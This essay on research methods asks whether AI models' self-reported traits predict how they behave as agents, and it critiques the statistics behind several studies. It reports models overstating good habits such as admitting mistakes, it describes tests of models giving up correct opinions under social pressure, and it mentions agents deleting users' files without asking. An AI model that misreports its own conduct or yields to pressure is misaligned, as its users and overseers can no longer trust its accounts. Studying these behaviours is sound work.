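Suppose a harness's request for plans raises the planning share by 8 percentage points and the type of task lowers it by 3, for a combined effect of 5 points. If the average combined effect over all transcripts is 2 points, a transcript with a planning share of 30 per cent has an adjusted share of 30 − 5 + 2 = 27 per cent.

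The regression needs the model term even though the formula doesn't subtract it. If a harness runs mostly one talkative model, a regression without that term would attribute the talkativeness to the harness, and the correction would remove the trait the researchers want to measure.

The correction assumes that a harness changes every model's behaviour by the same amount. If instructions to plan raise one model's planning share from 10 to 30 per cent and another's from 35 to 40 per cent, no single subtraction is right for both. Random assignment of models to harnesses would reduce this problem, but whoever ran each benchmark chose the pairing, perhaps because the harness suited the model. When two models never ran in the same harness, the comparison between them depends on how other models behaved in both harnesses.

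### Three filters and six factors

Zhao and colleagues kept only features that passed three tests:

| Test | What it asks | Minimum | Features left, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Do random halves of the transcripts for each model and type of task give similar averages? | .7 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Do models rank similarly on different types of task? | .3 | 118 |
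| Differences between models | What share of the variation between transcripts comes from the model? | .10 | 79 |

The last minimum, an intraclass correlation of .10, allows 90 per cent of the variation to come from differences between runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's habits. Averages are much more reliable. If transcripts are independent, the average of 30 has a reliability of (30 × .10)/(1 + 29 × .10), or .77. With 350 transcripts, about the number per model in this sample, the reliability is .97.

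A criterion that gives consistent results within and across tasks is an advance, because few laboratory tasks have passed comparable tests and most of the risk tasks given to people would probably fail them.

The test of consistency across tasks is less demanding than it sounds, though. At the minimum of .3, an average over 12 types of task would measure what the tasks have in common with a reliability of .84, but an average over two would have a reliability of only .46. The researchers required only two types of task per model, so some models' scores could depend heavily on which tasks they did.

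Factor analysis then reduced the 79 features to six factors, two based on actions and four on words.

| Factor | What raises the score | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next step, and planning again after each check or decision | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analysing results before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
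| Talkative | Full sentences with many articles and pronouns | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
| Responsible | "We", "you", "please", "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | Remarks such as "let me check" and "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | "Not", "never", "all", "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

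The researchers repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time. The two action factors were almost unchanged in every run. The absolutist factor was the least stable. It changed a great deal without the software engineering tasks, and no factor matched it without the dialogue tasks.

The published scores allow another check, apparently unintended, because they list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, under a short name and a dated one. If these are the same model, the two sets of scores should agree. On five factors they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly good, since two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1. On the absolutist factor they differ by 3.0, with one entry among the most absolutist in the sample and the other below average. The two sets of runs may have come from different tasks or harnesses, in which case the adjustment failed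 for this factor.

### How the factors compare with self-report

Zhao and colleagues paired four of the factors with Big Five traits. They expected planful and deliberate behaviour to go with conscientiousness, responsible language with agreeableness, and energetic language with extraversion.

None of the pairs correlated significantly. The largest correlation, between responsible language and agreeableness, was −.20, so the models that called themselves more agreeable used slightly less responsible language. The largest correlation in the expected direction was .12, between planful behaviour and conscientiousness. Energetic language and extraversion correlated at .07.

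The average absolute correlation over all pairs of factors and traits was .11. Unrelated scores would give about .10 with a sample of about 65 models, the number implied by the published significance levels. Three of the 30 correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level before correction for multiple tests, where chance would produce one or two, and none of the three was for a matched pair.

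The result therefore provides no evidence that Big Five self-reports predict how agents work, although a sample of 65 could miss a modest relationship. The reason is also unclear, because Zhao and colleagues don't describe how they gave the questionnaire or how consistent its scores were when it was repeated. The scores may have been too noisy to predict anything.

### Do the factors deserve their names?

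The three filters show that a feature repeats, but not that it measures what its name suggests. For the action factors, the first reason for doubt is the labels.

Zhao and colleagues had one person label 56 steps from eight transcripts and compared those labels with the model's. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was .30 over all groups of actions, .22 for planning, .14 for reasoning and −.16 for evaluating.

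In the published counts, the person marked planning in 11 steps and the model in 22, but they agreed on only seven. For reasoning, the person marked eight steps and the model 18, with four in common. For evaluating, the person marked seven and the model nine, with none in common. The feature most closely tied to the planful factor is the transition from evaluating to planning, so it depends on two of these labels.

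The labelling scheme seems usable. Two of its creators agreed on the ten groups with a kappa of .87, and a language model agreed with one of the creators with a kappa of .74. But the 20 sentences they labelled came from research papers, in which an author describes what an agent does. A sentence like "the agent checks its result" almost states its own label. An agent's own text is messier, and one remark may be a plan, a piece of reasoning and a comment on a result at once.

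Such poor labels could still produce stable factors if the labeller makes the same mistakes every time. If it treats every "let me" as a plan, models that write "let me" will look planful on all tasks, and the feature will pass all three filters. But the person may have been the less careful coder, and 56 steps are too few to tell. Several people would need to label a few hundred steps from many models. The researchers could then recalculate the planful scores from the human labels and check whether the models stay in the same order.

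Even perfect labels would capture only plans that appear in the text. A second agent that ran exactly the commands in the example without writing a word would solve the problem in the same order, but its planning share would be zero. A similar problem may lower the scores of OpenAI's models, nearly all of which are below average on the planful factor. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of most of its reasoning models, so plans made in that reasoning may never appear in the transcript. Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning stage and also scores low.

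The word factors avoid the labelling problem, because a program can count "please" without error. Their weakness is in inferring traits from words. Zhao and colleagues named the factors after seeing which features belonged together, and "responsible" overstates what a factor based on "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" measures. An agent could write "Thanks, we can remove these now" and still delete the wrong folder. The counts also include the model's reasoning, so writing "we need to check the log" to itself would raise a model's score without it being considerate to anybody.

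The pairings with Big Five traits are judgements too. Someone else might pair "responsible" with conscientiousness because of its name, or with no trait because of its content. A correlation of −.20 between agreeableness and a count of polite words is weak evidence against the questionnaire if agreeable agents have no particular reason to use those words, and at a command line they often have nobody to thank.

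Some of the factors may reflect a model's age more than its character. The responsible factor correlates at −.68 with release date, and the energetic factor at −.53. Newer models are more planful (.42), and planful models succeed more often (.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps agents succeed. It may, but newer models are presumably also more capable, which would produce a correlation between planfulness and success even if writing down a plan did nothing. A researcher could test this by having the same model do the same tasks with and without an instruction to state its plan.

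### Asking agents about specific habits

A questionnaire about agreeableness may simply be too remote from debugging, in line with the principle that questions should match the behaviour they are meant to predict. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, tested much closer questions. (Some of them also worked on the earlier comparison of questionnaires with reply probabilities.)

Three researchers and three language models read 408 transcripts of agents doing everyday tasks and noted how the agents differed. They used these notes to define 23 habits, each with a few possible labels and a rule about which evidence to use. One habit is how an agent revises its work after criticism. The agent may admit a mistake, say what changed and why, say only what changed, or revise without comment.

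Song and colleagues then wrote 86 new tasks based on what people ask Claude to do, such as travel planning. They ran each of 18 models three times on every task. Every model had the same general instructions and the same four tools, so differences between harnesses can't explain differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol simulated the user. It had facts that the agent could get by asking, and it could accept an answer or request changes.

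The labels are much more trustworthy than those in Zhao and colleagues' check. Three people labelled 17 transcripts on all 23 habits. Any two agreed on about 63 per cent of the labels, and at least two chose the same label in 364 of the 391 cases. The LLM judge that the researchers selected matched the majority in 83.5 per cent of those 364 cases. Choosing one of a few defined options for a whole transcript is probably easier than finding and naming every action in every step.

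The habits also carried over between tasks. When the researchers matched each model's profile from half of the tasks to the most similar profile from the other half, both profiles belonged to the same model about 90 per cent of the time.

#### What the models said they do

Fourteen of the models also answered one multiple-choice question per habit, ten times each, with the options in varying orders. The prompt told them to report their usual behaviour, not what an ideal assistant would do.

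On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour for 50.9 per cent of the habits, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from random answers. The rate ranged from 34.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly better than guessing, to 69.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The table compares the models' most frequent answer with their observed behaviour for seven of the habits. The observed figures leave out runs where the habit didn't apply.

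| Reported habit | Share of answers (%) | Share of observed behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when revising after criticism | 96.4 | 22.9 |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| States relevant uncertainty or assumptions with its conclusion | 100.0 | 31.3 |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100.0 | 42.8 |
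| Uses facts about the user to shape the answer | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Gives a checkable result without showing a check | 75.7 | 59.6 |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently | 67.9 | 27.4 |

Much of this looks like a description of a good assistant. But the last two rows don't fit that explanation, because the models reported these faults more often than they showed them.

The answers also contradicted each other. When asked how much they search the web, the models answered "not at all" 78 per cent of the time, but 42 per cent of their answers about when they search were "both before and after the first answer". A model may have no search tool while it answers a questionnaire, so it has to guess which tools the question assumes. A self-report question about an agent's habits should at least specify the tools.

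#### Do the answers describe the particular model?

Agreement of 50.9 per cent does not show that specific questions succeed where broad traits fail, because the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tested whether self-reports put models in the right order. Song and colleagues measured how often models pick their own most common behaviour, which a model can do without knowing anything specific to itself. For example, nearly all models tailor their answers to the user, so nearly any model that says it does will be right.

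The researchers also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of the other 13 models. The match was 48.7 per cent, only about two percentage points lower than with the model's own behaviour. This suggests that the questionnaire mostly describes assistants in general and would be of little help in choosing between two of them.

Some models may be exceptions. Claude Opus 5's answers matched its own behaviour for 56.5 per cent of the habits and other models' behaviour for only 31.8 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers also matched its own behaviour better, by 18 points. But six of the 14 models described the others better than themselves, and with only 23 questions per model, we would expect some large differences in both directions by chance. Asking the same models new questions would show whether Opus 5 really reports its habits better than most.

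Song and colleagues also compared the full spread of answers with the full spread of behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, self-reports scored .479 and random answers scored .581. The lower score for self-reports partly results from how the measure works. Suppose a model does one thing in 50 per cent of runs, another in 30 and a third in 20. If it correctly names the first as its usual behaviour every time, it scores .50. Random answers spread evenly over the three options score .83. The questions asked for typical behaviour, so the agreement rate is the fairer test.

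### Found transcripts or staged scenarios?

The main advantage of found transcripts is that the agent was doing a job set for another purpose, so no researcher chose the situation to suit a theory. The agent also had real tools and dozens of steps in which to show its habits. The weakness is that researchers don't control the conditions. Models are confounded with harnesses, and the situations that would reveal a trait may hardly ever occur. If a user disputes a correct answer in one transcript out of 200, a model with 350 transcripts will have faced fewer than two such disputes on average.

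A staged scenario deliberately creates the situation that researchers want to observe. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) used staged scenarios to profile ten small models. To measure how readily a model gives up an opinion, Jeong put every model through the same five turns of pressure: polite disagreement, a confident counter-claim, an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal and a challenge to the model's competence. The score includes the number of turns before the model changes its position. The share of opinions that changed ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the models.

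The design also separates skill from disposition. Jeong first checks that a model can follow an instruction, then creates a conflict between the instruction and what the model would do by default. Only the conflict counts towards the score, so a model that can't follow the instruction isn't mistaken for an independent one. Found transcripts offer no such check, so when an agent never runs the tests, it can be unclear whether it is careless or doesn't know how to run them.

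However, staging a test doesn't guarantee a useful measure. Jeong's pilot also tested compliance with formatting instructions, and all the models scored between .87 and .95, which left almost nothing to compare. A researcher who had staged only this test would have missed the large differences in how much models gave way on opinions. In the main study, the two kinds of compliance had a correlation of .002. That is a good reason not to combine them into a single score, but with nine models in the comparison and so little spread in the pilot scores, it can't establish Jeong's claim that they are fully independent.

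The more a researcher controls, the more the result depends on the researcher's choices. Song and colleagues' study falls between the two approaches, with realistic requests but invented users and a single harness. The harness could matter a great deal for some habits. Telling Gemma 4 31B to use decorative symbols extensively raised the share of runs in which it did so from 16.5 to 98.4 per cent. Telling it to change how it narrated its work raised the requested behaviour only from 0.6 to 2.7 per cent. A ranking of models by symbol use could therefore change completely in a product with different instructions, while a ranking by narration might change little.

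The most direct test would be to run, say, 20 models on the same tasks in each of three harnesses. If the models rank in the same order in all three, the habit belongs to the model, and it is fair to expect a questionnaire to predict it. If the order changes with the harness, a single score per model means little, and the questionnaire would have to describe each model together with its harness.

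Researchers could also combine the two approaches by starting a staged test from a found transcript. They could search existing records for moments when an agent was about to delete or overwrite a user's files, restore the files as they were, and let every model continue from that point. Each model would face the same real situation, and researchers could record whether it asked the user before changing the files. The models might imitate the one that began the work, so researchers should use transcripts from several models and check whether the results depend on which model wrote the earlier steps.

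## How should a weak correlation be interpreted?

Studies repeatedly find correlations of about .1 between self-report and behaviour. The average was .09 when people rated free text, and it was .07 between extraversion and energetic language in agent transcripts. At least six problems other than uninformative self-descriptions can produce a correlation this low, and each needs a different remedy. Depending on the problem, a study may need a better questionnaire, more ratings to reduce noise, or more models.

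| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| No link | The correlation stays near zero, with a narrow interval, after researchers have fixed every other problem |
| Noisy criterion | Two halves of the behavioural data rank the models differently, and the correlation rises as researchers collect more data |
| Faulty questionnaire score | Models that agree more with a statement also agree more with its opposite |
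| Too little spread | Models differ from each other barely more than one model differs from itself on repeated measurement |
| Mismatch of breadth | The trait predicts an average over many tasks, though it hardly predicts any one of them |
| Wrong unit of comparison | The correlation between models differs in size or sign from the correlation within each model |
| Too few cases | The interval includes both zero and a useful correlation |

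Several of these can be true at once, and their effects multiply. Suppose self-report and behaviour really correlate .40 across a wide range of models. A study whose models cover half that spread of self-reports would observe a correlation of about .21. If half the variance in the behavioural scores is also noise, the correlation drops to .15. If half the variance in the questionnaire scores comes from something other than the trait as well, it drops to .11.

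### How noise lowers a correlation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliable measurement weakens a correlation, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-report × reliability of criterion)

The self-reports in Contreras's study were almost perfectly repeatable, so nearly all the attenuation comes from the human ratings. For verbosity, the ratings had a reliability of .31, and √.31 is about .56. Even if self-reported verbosity perfectly predicted the behaviour, the observed correlation would average only .56. Dividing the observed .40 by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of about .72.

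For guardedness, the reliability was .62, which limits the observable correlation to about .79. Correcting for this changes the correlation from −.14 to −.18, which is still small and in the wrong direction. A noisy criterion shrinks a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it on average, so noise in the ratings can't explain the absence of a strong positive correlation. A modest one could still have been missed because of which models were sampled. By the standard formula, a correlation of −.14 in 25 models has a 95 per cent interval from about −.51 to .27, and correcting the upper end gives .34.

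The corrected correlation for verbosity is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. A reliability of .31 corresponds to a correlation of about .18 between two halves of the ratings, and with 25 models, the confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −.23 to .54. Contreras averaged over 1,000 random splits, which removes the uncertainty from how the ratings were split but not from which models were studied. If the true reliability were .70, which corresponds to a correlation between halves near the top of that interval, the corrected correlation would be .48. If the reliability were .16, the corrected correlation would be 1, and any lower reliability would push it above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

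Researchers who correct the estimate also have to correct its interval, because the correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty. For verbosity, the reported interval of −.18 to .70 becomes −.32 to 1.26.

The reliability estimate must also account for variation between a model's replies. Each model's human ratings came from only 7 to 19 different replies, and most replies had several ratings, so ratings of the same reply could end up in both halves. If a model happened to write one unusually cautious reply, it would look cautious in both halves, and this accident would raise the estimate as if it were a real difference between models. Reliability for a fresh set of replies is probably lower than .31 to .62.

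The formula also cannot explain why the questionnaire and the scenario items don't agree, because it assumes that two versions of a measure differ only by random noise.

Collecting more data would be better than correcting the correlation for unreliability. With four times as many ratings, spread over new replies, a reliability of .31 should rise to about .64. If the true correlation for verbosity is .72, the observed one should then rise from .40 to about .58. If it falls instead, the .40 was probably inflated by chance.

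### When the score reflects how a model uses the scale

A questionnaire score can also be very repeatable but measure the wrong thing. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five inventory and 24 risk scales and tasks from Frey and colleagues' battery.

The method separates the effect of a trait on an answer from the effect of response bias. A neurotic respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent with a response bias leans towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content, so the bias moves both answers in the same direction.

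Suppose a model averages 4.5 on the worry items and 2.5 on the calm items, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference is 1, so the model's trait score is 1 point above the midpoint, or 4. The average of the two is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint, so its response bias is +0.5.

Correlating the same two averages across respondents shows which influence is larger. In a sample of 20,993 people, the correlation between the averages for ordinary and reversed items (before reverse-scoring) ranged from −.69 to −.82, depending on the trait. For example, people who said they worried tended to deny that they kept their cool. Across the 56 models, the correlations were positive (.61 to .81), so models that agreed more with the ordinary items also agreed more with the reversed ones.

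If *r* is this correlation, the share of variance that comes from response bias is (1 + *r*)/2. For neuroticism, that is (1 + .68)/2, or 84 per cent, in models and (1 − .82)/2, or 9 per cent, in people. Across the five traits, the share was 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. When the five models that gave the same answer to every item were excluded, the correlations were still between .55 and .74.

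This bias can make a bad scale look excellent. Meyer and colleagues found alphas of .85 to .96 on scales with few or no reversed items. On evenly balanced scales, the items hardly correlated with each other, and alpha fell to −.52 for one task. Across 29 scales and tasks, the share of reversed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 in people.

Response bias can greatly reduce criterion validity. When a scale has no reversed items, a model's score is its trait plus its bias. If bias accounts for 84 per cent of the score's variance, the score correlates only √.16, or .40, with the trait itself. A trait that correlated .30 with behaviour would then appear to correlate .12. In an evenly balanced scale, the bias cancels out once the researcher reverse-scores the reversed items. But if the models hardly differ in the trait, the balanced score will be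 mostly noise.

But the 81 to 90 per cent is a share, so it doesn't show how large the bias is. Training may have made models describe themselves similarly, which would reduce the variance in traits and make even a moderate bias look dominant. The ten proprietary models had a typical bias no larger than people's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large for openness and extraversion. The other 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, many of them far weaker than the models in Contreras's study.

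The evidence on tasks is also less clear than the evidence on questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues treat a preference for option A or B as the equivalent of agreeing with everything. But in one of their gambling tasks, the risky option switched position depending on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that chose the safe option for gains and the risky one for losses, as people often do, would appear to prefer one letter.

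The study found that response bias could produce weak correlations, but it didn't test whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour. Other researchers need to check whether response bias affects their own data. Contreras's boldness and verbosity scales are the most susceptible to it because they have few reversed items. Yet verbosity had the strongest correlation with human ratings, so response bias can't fully explain the differences between traits.

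Contreras reports gaps of at most 0.22 points between ordinary and reversed items. If these are averages over models, they are only partly reassuring, because opposite biases would cancel out. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Correlating the two sets of item averages across the 25 models would be a better test, and Contreras has released the data for it.

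### Too little spread among models

A correlation also falls when the models in a study are very similar. If self-report and behaviour correlate .50 in a broad population, the correlation will be only about .28 in a sample with half the spread in self-report, even with perfect measurement.

Deference is the clearest example of a restricted range in Contreras's study. The models' self-reported deference scores ran from 1.01 to 1.98 on the 1-to-5 scale, so all the models rated themselves as undeferential, while responsiveness scores ran from 1.49 to 3.79. The correlation of −.10 between self-reported deference and human ratings is therefore poor evidence about how the two would be related if some models rated themselves as deferential.

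Less spread also lowers reliability, which is the share of variation that comes from real differences. If the models had differed half as much in guardedness and the ratings had been just as noisy, the reliability would have been .29 instead of .62. Researchers therefore can't assume that a reliability estimate from one set of models applies to another.

In 2018, Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner described a related problem, the reliability paradox. In the Stroop task, for example, nearly everyone is slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, so the effect replicates easily. But when people slow down by similar amounts, the task is bad at telling them apart. Hedge and colleagues found low reliability for individual differences in most of the classic tasks they tested.

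A researcher who chooses criterion tasks because they "work" on every model risks the same mistake. Including older, smaller or unusually trained models would increase the spread, but those models may also be less capable, so a higher correlation could come from differences in skill. The researcher would have to check whether the correlation also holds among models of similar ability.

### Averaging over more behaviour

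The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that single acts are poor evidence for or against a trait. He found that people's behaviour on one day poorly predicted their behaviour on another, but averages over many days were much more stable.

Suppose 20 tasks correlate only .10 with one another. Their average has a reliability of (20 × .10)/(1 + 19 × .10), or .69, as a measure of what the tasks have in common. A trait that correlates .11 with each task could therefore correlate about .29 with the average.

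But averaging helps only if the tasks have something in common. If they correlate .02 with one another, the average of 20 tasks has a reliability of just .29. The card and balloon tasks may have little in common for models, because steering effects carried over so little between them.

Too little averaging doesn't explain the weak correlation in the transcript results either, because Zhao and colleagues' scores already average hundreds of runs per model. Those scores can still cover a narrow range of behaviour, though, and counting polite words in more transcripts won't show how an agent handles a disagreement.

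Researchers can test this explanation by adding tasks one at a time. If breadth is the problem, the correlation between the trait and the average score across tasks should rise roughly as the formula predicts. If the correlation stays flat, they should look for another explanation.

### Positive between models, negative within each

In this invented example, three models each report their caution and make ten choices under three settings. Each cell gives self-reported caution, then the number of cautious choices.

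| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0; 3 | 1.5; 2 | 2.0; 1 | 1.5; 2 | −1 |
| B | 2.5; 6 | 3.0; 5 | 3.5; 4 | 3.0; 5 | −1 |
| C | 4.0; 9 | 4.5; 8 | 5.0; 7 | 4.5; 8 | −1 |

Within each of the three models, the settings that raise self-reported caution lower the number of cautious choices, and the correlation is −1. Across the models, average self-reported caution and the average number of cautious choices have a correlation of +1. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of .80, which describes neither relationship.

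Someone could rely on the questionnaire here to choose between the three models, but not to choose a setting for model B, which behaves least cautiously at the setting where its self-reported caution is highest.

An average over models can also hide large differences between them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put task-specific questions and tasks in the same conversation, the average correlation within a model was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reader who saw only the average of the two, .11, might conclude that answers and behaviour were unrelated, although both models showed strong relationships in opposite directions. Some of that strength probably comes from scoring each model on two strategies, but researchers should still report each model's correlation along with the average.

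### How many models are enough?

Even with perfect measures, a small sample gives an imprecise correlation. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95 per cent interval from about −.11 to .62. The true correlation could be zero or stronger than nearly any found in research on human personality.

If the true correlation is .30, a study of 25 models has only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 85 models. Contreras puts the number at about 50 for a true correlation of .40, and it would be nearly 800 for .10.

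The table gives approximate intervals for three of Zhao and colleagues' matched pairs, assuming a sample of about 65 models. This sample size is inferred from the reported p values (for example, p = .58 for a correlation of .07).

| Self-report and transcript factor | Correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and energetic language | .07 | −.18 to .31 |
| Conscientiousness and planful behaviour | .12 | −.13 to .35 |
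| Agreeableness and responsible language | −.20 | −.42 to .05 |

None of the three correlations is significant, but that doesn't show that there is no relationship. The interval for agreeableness excludes the usual human figure of .30, which is evidence that the link is weaker than that in these models. The interval for extraversion just includes .30, and the one for conscientiousness includes it comfortably, so neither rules out a link of that size.

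The upper end of an interval is more informative than the p value because it shows how strong the correlation could still be. For the average over Contreras's five traits, the upper end is .18. Noise in the ratings limits the observable correlation to about .66 on average, and dividing .18 by that ceiling gives roughly .27. So even after allowing for noise, the average correlation is probably below .30, although it could be higher for one of the five traits.

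Showing that a correlation is practically zero would be much harder. Even if researchers observed a correlation of exactly zero, they would need about 43 independent models to rule out a true correlation of .30, and about 385 to rule out .10.

#### Why repeated runs don't count as more models

Running each model many times does not increase the number of models in the sample. Contreras's 25 models answered every questionnaire item 30 times, which makes 750 runs. Treating these runs as 750 separate cases would misleadingly narrow the interval around a correlation of .30 from [−.11, .62] to [.23, .36].

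Treating repeated runs of the same model as independent data points would make the correlation look more precise than it is. Running one model thirty times measures that model more exactly, but adds no evidence about whether other models follow the same pattern. It would be like measuring 25 people's height 30 times each and claiming a sample of 750 people. Contreras avoids this by testing the correlation on one average per model.

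The 25 models may not be fully independent either, because they came from only 17 developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. If the 25 were only as informative as 17 independent models, the interval around .30 would widen to −.21 to .68. The actual loss of information is hard to estimate because models from the same developer can also differ a great deal.

The choice of method can decide whether a result looks significant. Contreras analysed the 906 individual ratings in several ways. The link for verbosity had a p value of .011 when the analysis grouped the ratings by model, and .10 when it also allowed for differences between replies and between raters.

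The same caution applies to studies of settings. Kocielnik and colleagues report an average correlation of .25 across all four tasks, with a narrow interval of .22 to .28. That interval may describe the average for their 11 models, but the correlations for individual models ranged from −.53 to .75, so it can't be used to predict the correlation for another model.

### Is the human figure the right bar?

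The usual human benchmark goes back to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Zhao and colleagues cite it for a correlation of around .30 between traits and matching behaviour, while Kocielnik and colleagues cite it for correlations that rarely exceed .20. Mischel gave a range of .20 to .30. With a benchmark of .20, the transcript results for extraversion and conscientiousness are even less conclusive.

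Mischel took these low figures as a reason to doubt that broad traits explain much behaviour. David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied in 1983 that situational effects in some of social psychology's most famous experiments were not much larger, at around .40 when converted to correlations. In 2019 they suggested that psychologists treat a well-estimated correlation of .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large.

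Those labels don't show how useful a correlation is to a user. If scores follow a bell curve and a questionnaire correlates .10 with caution, the higher-scoring of two random models will be the more cautious one about 53 per cent of the time. This rises to 60 per cent at .30 and 66 per cent at .47, the human figure for specific intentions. The benefit grows with the number of candidates. A developer who picked the highest-scoring of 100 models could expect it to be about a quarter of a standard deviation more cautious than average at .10, and three quarters at .30.

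A correlation of .30 is probably too high a bar for laboratory tasks. Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht argued in 2020 that self-reports and tasks correlate weakly in people partly because many tasks are unreliable. They also pointed out that people report what they usually do on a questionnaire, while a task measures their performance in one structured situation. In Frey and colleagues' data, the average correlation between risk questionnaires and risk tasks was only .06. By that standard, a correlation of .1 between a model's self-reported caution and its card choices would not be unusual.

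In other respects, the standard used for human questionnaires may be too lenient for models. A model can answer a questionnaire 30 times in fresh conversations without getting tired, so noise in self-report is a weaker excuse for a weak correlation. A questionnaire that predicts behaviour only modestly is still worth having for people, because their everyday behaviour is hard to observe, but a model's behaviour can usually be sampled directly with little effort.

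A questionnaire should also add something to what users already know. In Zhao and colleagues' data, a model's release date predicts responsible language much better than its self-reported agreeableness does. Even a questionnaire that reached a correlation of .30 would be of little use if release date accounted for the whole relationship.

### Why a strong correlation needs checking too

In a study of 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant. If the true correlation is .20, every significant result in the expected direction will therefore be roughly double the true value or more. Funder and Ozer warned in 2019 that correlations of .40 or more in psychology are often overestimates, and the same warning applies to small studies of models.

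One unusual model can produce a correlation on its own. If 24 models show no correlation between self-report and behaviour, adding one that scores four standard deviations above their mean on both raises the correlation to .39. Researchers should plot the models and recalculate the correlation with each one left out in turn.

Capability can also produce a correlation by affecting both measures. If capability correlates .70 with each score, the scores will correlate .49 (.70 × .70) even if nothing else connects them. Researchers can check for this by comparing models of similar capability or by controlling for results on a separate capability benchmark.

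Response bias usually hides a relationship between a questionnaire and a task, but it can create one when both measures share the bias. Suppose every item in a risk questionnaire describes taking a risk, and the risky gamble is always the second option. A model that tends to choose high numbers and later options will look reckless on both measures. If that tendency accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in each score, the scores will correlate .80 even if models have no attitude to risk. Meyer and colleagues found that models' biases carried over less well between questionnaires and tasks than within either, so the effect should usually be smaller than in this example. Reversing half the items and swapping the options on half the trials would largely remove it.

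When LLM judges supply the ratings, a shared idea of what a good assistant sounds like may produce agreement that won't last. Questions that prime the behaviour in the same conversation also produce such agreement.

The most convincing check is to repeat the test on new models. A researcher who finds a correlation of .60 in 25 models could publish the items, the task and the scoring rules, then apply them unchanged to the next 25 models that developers release. The researcher could no longer pick the scale that gave the best result or exclude a model that didn't fit, so a correlation that came from such choices would probably shrink.
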